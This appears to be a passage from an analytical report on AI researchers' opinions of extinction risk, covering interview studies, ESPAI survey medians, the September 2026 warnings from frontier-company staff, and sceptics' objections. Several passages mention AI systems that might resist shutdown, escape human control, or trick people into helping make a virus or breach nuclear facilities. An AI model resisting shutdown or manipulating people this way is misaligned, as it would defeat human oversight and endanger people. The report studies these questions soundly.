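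### Agreement without involvement

Of the 37 interviewees who accepted the alignment argument at some point and answered a question about working on the problem, 25 said no. Nine of the 13 who never accepted the argument also said no, which is almost the same share. This comparison probably understates the effect of accepting the argument, since Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected it, and the 13 may have been unusually open to working on the problem. But the 25 are good evidence that researchers can accept the argument and still decline to work on the problem.

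Their reasons were mostly practical. *Interviews* reports that people who weren't interested often felt it wasn't their problem to address, because they had other priorities, interests, skills or positions. Others thought they weren't close enough to the forefront of the research to be a good fit. Nearly all of the 13 who were potentially interested said they would first need to learn more, have a more specific research question or get some incentive.

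The request for a specific question makes sense given how research careers work. A doctoral student needs a problem they can make progress on within a year or so, with the computers and data they have, and that reviewers will recognise as a contribution. The claim that a future system may resist shutdown doesn't give them such a problem. Gates concludes that anyone who wants researchers to take up alignment should offer concrete projects close to their current work rather than rely on general philosophical ideas. That follows from what the interviewees said, but Gates didn't test whether concrete projects would have recruited more of them.

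Duvenaud describes his own research area as "a really fun niche" with satisfying problems within his reach and no need for a giant engineering effort. He calls choosing it "almost a lifestyle issue". The same considerations would keep many researchers in their current areas, though he wasn't explaining a refusal to work on safety. A researcher who enjoys a problem and publishes on it every year gives up a lot by moving to one that may have no answer.

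The field's incentives probably matter too. Six interviewees complained that machine learning concentrates too much on benchmarks or performance, meaning scores on standard tests. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates recommends an essay about the field and says its discussion of incentives resembles things interviewees sometimes said. These remarks suggest some researchers see publication incentives as a problem, but nobody counted how many turned down safety work because of these incentives.

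Researchers who decline to work on alignment may still care about it. When Gates asked some interviewees how they would change their colleagues' attitudes, the most common answer, given by 18 of the 41 who responded, was to have them care more about ethics or safety. A researcher who thinks other people are better placed to work on alignment may be right, but anyone can reason this way, including the people who are best placed.

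### Motives that other people attribute to researchers

Each side also explains the other's opinions in ways the other would probably reject. Field suggests respondents may have changed their minds so little after the reading because they were defensive or found it hard to update their beliefs. Respondents who found the passage unconvincing would have given the same answers, so the result isn't evidence of defensiveness. Field also compares scepticism about AI safety to scepticism about climate science. That comparison assumes the case for AI risk is about as well established as climate science, which is what the sceptics dispute.

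The evidence counts against the common suspicion that researchers dismiss the risk mainly because their salaries depend on building AI. If money had a large effect, researchers in industry should be clearly less worried than those in universities. In the 2023 ESPAI round, the two groups gave the same median probability of extinction, and in Gates's interviews people in industry were only slightly less likely to accept both arguments. These results don't rule out self-interest, because university researchers also have careers in AI to protect.

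Some sceptics likewise attribute worry about AI to misunderstanding of the technology or to funding from effective altruists.

People's accounts of their own motives aren't fully reliable. When Gates asked Duvenaud what motivated him, Duvenaud said that our motivations aren't very clear to us and guessed that "status or something" came first. A researcher who says that alignment lacks concrete problems may sincerely believe it and also be reluctant to leave a comfortable field. Answering the stated reason is still more useful than alleging a hidden motive, because offering a concrete problem would show whether the lack of one was the obstacle. An allegation gives the researcher nothing to check, and the objection could be correct whatever the motive.

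### Whether extinction language puts researchers off collaborating

The surveys and interviews by AI Impacts, Field and Gates provide almost no direct evidence on whether talk of extinction drives away researchers who would otherwise help, as people in the AI safety community often worry it does. None of them tested whether researchers were less willing to collaborate after hearing about extinction than after hearing a milder case for the same work.

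Some researchers dislike the tone of extinction-risk framing. The respondents who rated reading materials for Gates and Collin Burns disliked an emphasis on fear, and Gates found that public talk of the Terminator commonly frustrated interviewees. One of Field's respondents called it a misconception that AI will become conscious and "try to eliminate humans like many movies". But researchers who dislike talk of killer robots can still join a project on supervising AI systems, particularly if the people running it share their dislike.

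Thomas Dietterich's refusal to answer ESPAI is the clearest case of someone declining to take part because of the framing. But it is a single case, and he declined only a questionnaire, so it doesn't establish whether the framing makes researchers less willing to collaborate. Field's reading experiment doesn't establish this either, because it measured beliefs and didn't ask anyone to collaborate.

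Gates's follow-up is weak evidence against a strong effect. Nearly everyone Gates emailed months later replied, and 72 of those 82 people agreed to share an anonymised transcript publicly, so the arguments evidently hadn't made most of them want to cut off contact. However, Gates had paid them, had been friendly, and was asking for very little.

Some people who argue for AI safety have doubts about their own approach. Trötzmüller and Gates turned the interviews into an online guide where readers choose an objection and read a counterargument. In *AI Safety Arguments*, they wonder whether giving people a lot of text that tries to counter their arguments might create resistance. Gates also suspects that an interviewer needs some standing in the researcher's group, for example as a colleague or a student in the same department. One reader of the transcripts worried that the AI safety community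 was insular and out of touch with what mainstream researchers think about advanced AI.

The community can also attract people. Duvenaud said that a "surprisingly awesome group of people" was probably why he had stayed close to AI safety, and that some of them had raised his expectations of what a human life can look like. These impressions come from people who chose to engage, so they can't show how many others the community puts off. *Big Picture AI Safety* has the same limitation, since everyone interviewed for it was at least partly persuaded that AI is an existential risk.

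A research group could test this directly and fairly cheaply by emailing machine learning researchers about a paid project on supervising AI agents. The email would tell a random half that the work might help prevent human extinction and the other half that it would make the agents more reliable, but would otherwise be identical. If about 2.3% replied to the reliability version, the rate Arkose got from its emails, the group would need to send roughly 2,000 emails of each kind to have a good chance of detecting whether the extinction version halved the replies. It could then count how many people in each half joined the project and were still working on it six months later.

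## Interviews with researchers at frontier AI companies

ESPAI finds its respondents through their papers. Frontier companies publish less and less, so the 2024 round probably has too few of their researchers, according to Portfolio. Those missing include people who work with models nobody outside their company has seen.

The 2023 medians for industry and university researchers matched, but "industry" covered people at any kind of company, and only those who still published, so the figures don't isolate the views of researchers at frontier companies. The other evidence about frontier companies consists of a small interview study, a series of videos and some public statements, which show what particular researchers think but not how many of their colleagues agree.

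### Interviews about automated AI research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews that Severin Field conducted with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could do AI research. If such systems could design better successors, which then designed better ones still, progress might speed up until it no longer needed people. Many predictions of extinction within a few years rely on something like this scenario, called an intelligence explosion.

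Seven participants worked at frontier companies, defined as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked at other companies and two at non-profits. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14% accepted. They found seven participants by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops, including one on self-improving models. The other ten came through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from the AI safety training programme that funded the study. Most participants therefore already had some interest in the subject.

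The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Field asked how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and what risks would follow. Participants also said whether their colleagues talked about the subject and were worried or excited about it. Field didn't ask participants for a probability of extinction.

Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, participants said it would amplify all the other risks, and in 17 they feared that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. These worries don't necessarily involve extinction. Six participants, for example, were concerned that one company or country could gain a lead that nobody else could close.

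Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected fundamental obstacles. One PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that change the direction of a field. But the groups' views overlapped. A professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, and one company researcher expected change to be much more gradual than talk of an explosion suggests. Only five participants did not rank the risk among the most severe, so at least four of the nine academics did.

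The two groups also differed in what they could comfortably discuss at work. All the participants at frontier companies reported regular conversations about these scenarios, and one was impressed by how openly the company's leaders raised them. A PhD student said that raising them in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If this is common, some academics may avoid discussing extinction to protect their reputations, whatever they think of the arguments. Michael and colleagues had raised a similar possibility after finding that language researchers misjudged one another's opinions.

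Field and colleagues used the language model Claude to sort participants into the categories in their charts, and their published example prompt includes the type of organisation the participant worked for. This information could have biased Claude towards classifying ambiguous answers from company researchers as confident and those from academics as sceptical. Sorting the transcripts again without it would be an easy way to check whether this bias affected the comparison between groups.

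### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces his post, in which he described spending three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

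In The Daily Beast's *AI Insiders Issue Terrifying Warning to All Humanity*, Coxon also says that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press but express fear in private. He may well be right, but he names nobody, so outsiders can't check the claim. Replying to Coxon's post, the political scientist Ian Bremmer said he was surprised by such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". If Bremmer meant the job at Anthropic, Coxon got most of his experience at OpenAI and is a better witness to opinion there than at Anthropic.

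Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), publicly supported Coxon while still working there. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, he gives a more than 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within the next decade. He also said that Anthropic still had no plan for reliably aligning superintelligent systems with human goals.

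News reports sometimes made these claims stronger. Hubinger's ten-year period ends in 2036, while Coxon's deadline is the end of the 2020s. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article combines the two, giving a more than 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity "this decade". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline calls this an extinction warning, but people could permanently lose control and survive.

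### Khlaaf's and Xing's objections

A CNN story carried by Scripps News examined how software could kill everyone. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, a common complaint among sceptical researchers. She also said of nuclear weapons that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet, which limits how an AI system could reach their controls. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to get in on a USB drive.

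However, Stuxnet did get in, so the example shows that an attack is possible but may need a person's help. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, told CNN that a much smarter AI could trick someone into helping, though he was talking about making a virus.

Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks a virus would be far harder to make than extinction scenarios suggest, because the parts have to come together in the right order, at the right temperature and in the right environment, and one mistake can ruin it. He pointed out that plans for chemical weapons are already online, but that laws and supply controls keep the weapons rare. He called appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". He accepts them in casual conversation, but wants physical evidence for each step before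 anyone bases legislation on them.

Nate Soares replied that the details hardly matter, because an AI able to improve itself would find methods people can't imagine. Khlaaf had complained that the prediction was hard to test, and this reply makes it harder. Xing's argument also has a gap, because existing controls stop most human criminals, but an AI system with plenty of money and many human helpers might get further. Neither side offered evidence of how much further.

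Neither objection has much bearing on Christiano's warning, because people could lose control of AI without a virus or a nuclear war. A researcher could agree with everything Khlaaf and Xing told CNN and still answer 10% to ESPAI's main question, which covers severe disempowerment as well as extinction.

### Palisade's video interviews

In the weeks after Coxon's resignation, Palisade Research published video interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Palisade is a non-profit that studies AI hacking and whether people can control advanced models. The Czech technology site smartmania.cz reports that it had recorded 22 interviews and published 12 of them.

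Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI causes extinction at 10% or more. He calls this "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, expects a superintelligence to have almost godlike power and thinks probably nobody would control it.

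Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risk. In Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, he adds that companies would keep building these systems if he left. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Since people with similar fears can make opposite decisions, staying at a company isn't good evidence that someone is unworried. Irving told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much they need each other's cooperation to slow down, and that one could stop on its own.

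Researchers give a wider range of motives when they speak off the record. In a podcast summary, Qureshi describes long interviews with frontier company researchers who acknowledge the risks but keep building. Some are optimistic about what AI will do for humanity, or think the technology will come regardless. Others fear ending up in a "permanent underclass", or want to build a worthy successor to humanity. Someone who wants to build a successor might expect AI to replace people without considering that a disaster. This view is hard to express in response to ESPAI's general question, which gives extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome. Confidential interviews may bring out opinions that employees wouldn't express on camera, but other researchers can't check the interviews.

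According to smartmania.cz, Palisade acknowledges in its FAQ that it approached people for the series through its own contacts, that most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and that safety teams are over-represented. Palisade also says it basically agrees with Coxon. Ladish, the only person in the series who had worked at Anthropic, is Palisade's executive director, so the published interviews include nobody from Anthropic who is independent of Palisade.

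### Comparing these probabilities with survey medians

Most of the individual statements differ from ESPAI's question in outcome, time limit or both. A dash means the press accounts include no time limit.

| Source | Outcome | Time limit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Extinction | 10 years | More than 10% |
| Nanda | Extinction | – | At least 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | – | About 50% |
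| Christiano | Irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | "Meaningful risk" |
| ESPAI main version, 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | Median 10% |
| ESPAI 100-year version, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 100 years | Median 5% |

Nanda's answer made headlines, but it would be fairly ordinary among conference authors. In the 2024 ESPAI round, 51% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, although they were asked about disempowerment as well as extinction. Irving's estimate of even odds is less typical, but Portfolio reports that 26% of respondents gave at least 25%.

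Hubinger's 10% estimate covers only the next ten years, so it is a much stronger claim than the 2024 survey median of 10% and can't be treated as agreement with the typical respondent. A respondent who thought there was a 10% chance of disaster spread evenly over a century would put the chance in the next ten years at only about 1%. If there were instead a 10% chance of disaster in every decade, the chance over a century would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Hubinger's estimate doesn't commit him to that figure, since he may think most of the danger comes around the time superintelligence arrives.

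### Interest, selection and knowledge

Some people suspect that company researchers gain from dramatic claims. The Los Angeles Times reports the cynical view that the biggest companies stress the danger to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. Sceptical participants in the study by Field and colleagues said that companies have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do because they depend on investors. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

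This suspicion fits a chief executive's speech better than it fits some of the September statements. Coxon left his job and accused both of his former employers of acting irresponsibly. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is poor advertising for the company. Self-interest could still affect researchers in a subtler way, because their own safety work becomes more important the more dangerous AI seems.

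Selection probably explains more. Company participants told Field that "deep believers" in advanced AI often leave universities for frontier companies. Safety teams are likely to be even more selective, since someone who thought AI could never cause a catastrophe would have little reason to join one. It is therefore unsurprising that many people on these teams are worried, though that doesn't mean they are wrong.

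Coxon is a partial exception because he worked on pretraining. Concern about the pace of development also extends well beyond a few safety researchers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of frontier companies, had 1,134 signatories by 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI both signed. But the list doesn't show how many employees declined, and people can want to control the pace of AI development whatever probability they assign to extinction.

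The argument that company researchers know more is strongest on how fast AI is improving. A former company researcher told Field that people inside the companies had repeatedly seen arguments against rapid progress proved wrong. Conference authors moved their HLMI forecasts more than 15 years earlier between the 2022 and 2024 ESPAI rounds, which suggests they had underestimated the pace. Company researchers can also see problems with unreleased models. In early September, Hubinger wrote that checking whether models are aligned was "starting to get really hard", according to Axios.

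Someone can know how quickly models improve, or how badly they sometimes behave, without knowing how difficult it is to make a virus or break into a nuclear facility. Xing's training in microbiology is more useful for judging how difficult it is to make a virus than experience on an AI safety team. Experience inside a frontier company also doesn't always lead people to accept the extinction claim. Khlaaf worked on safety at OpenAI and remains unconvinced.
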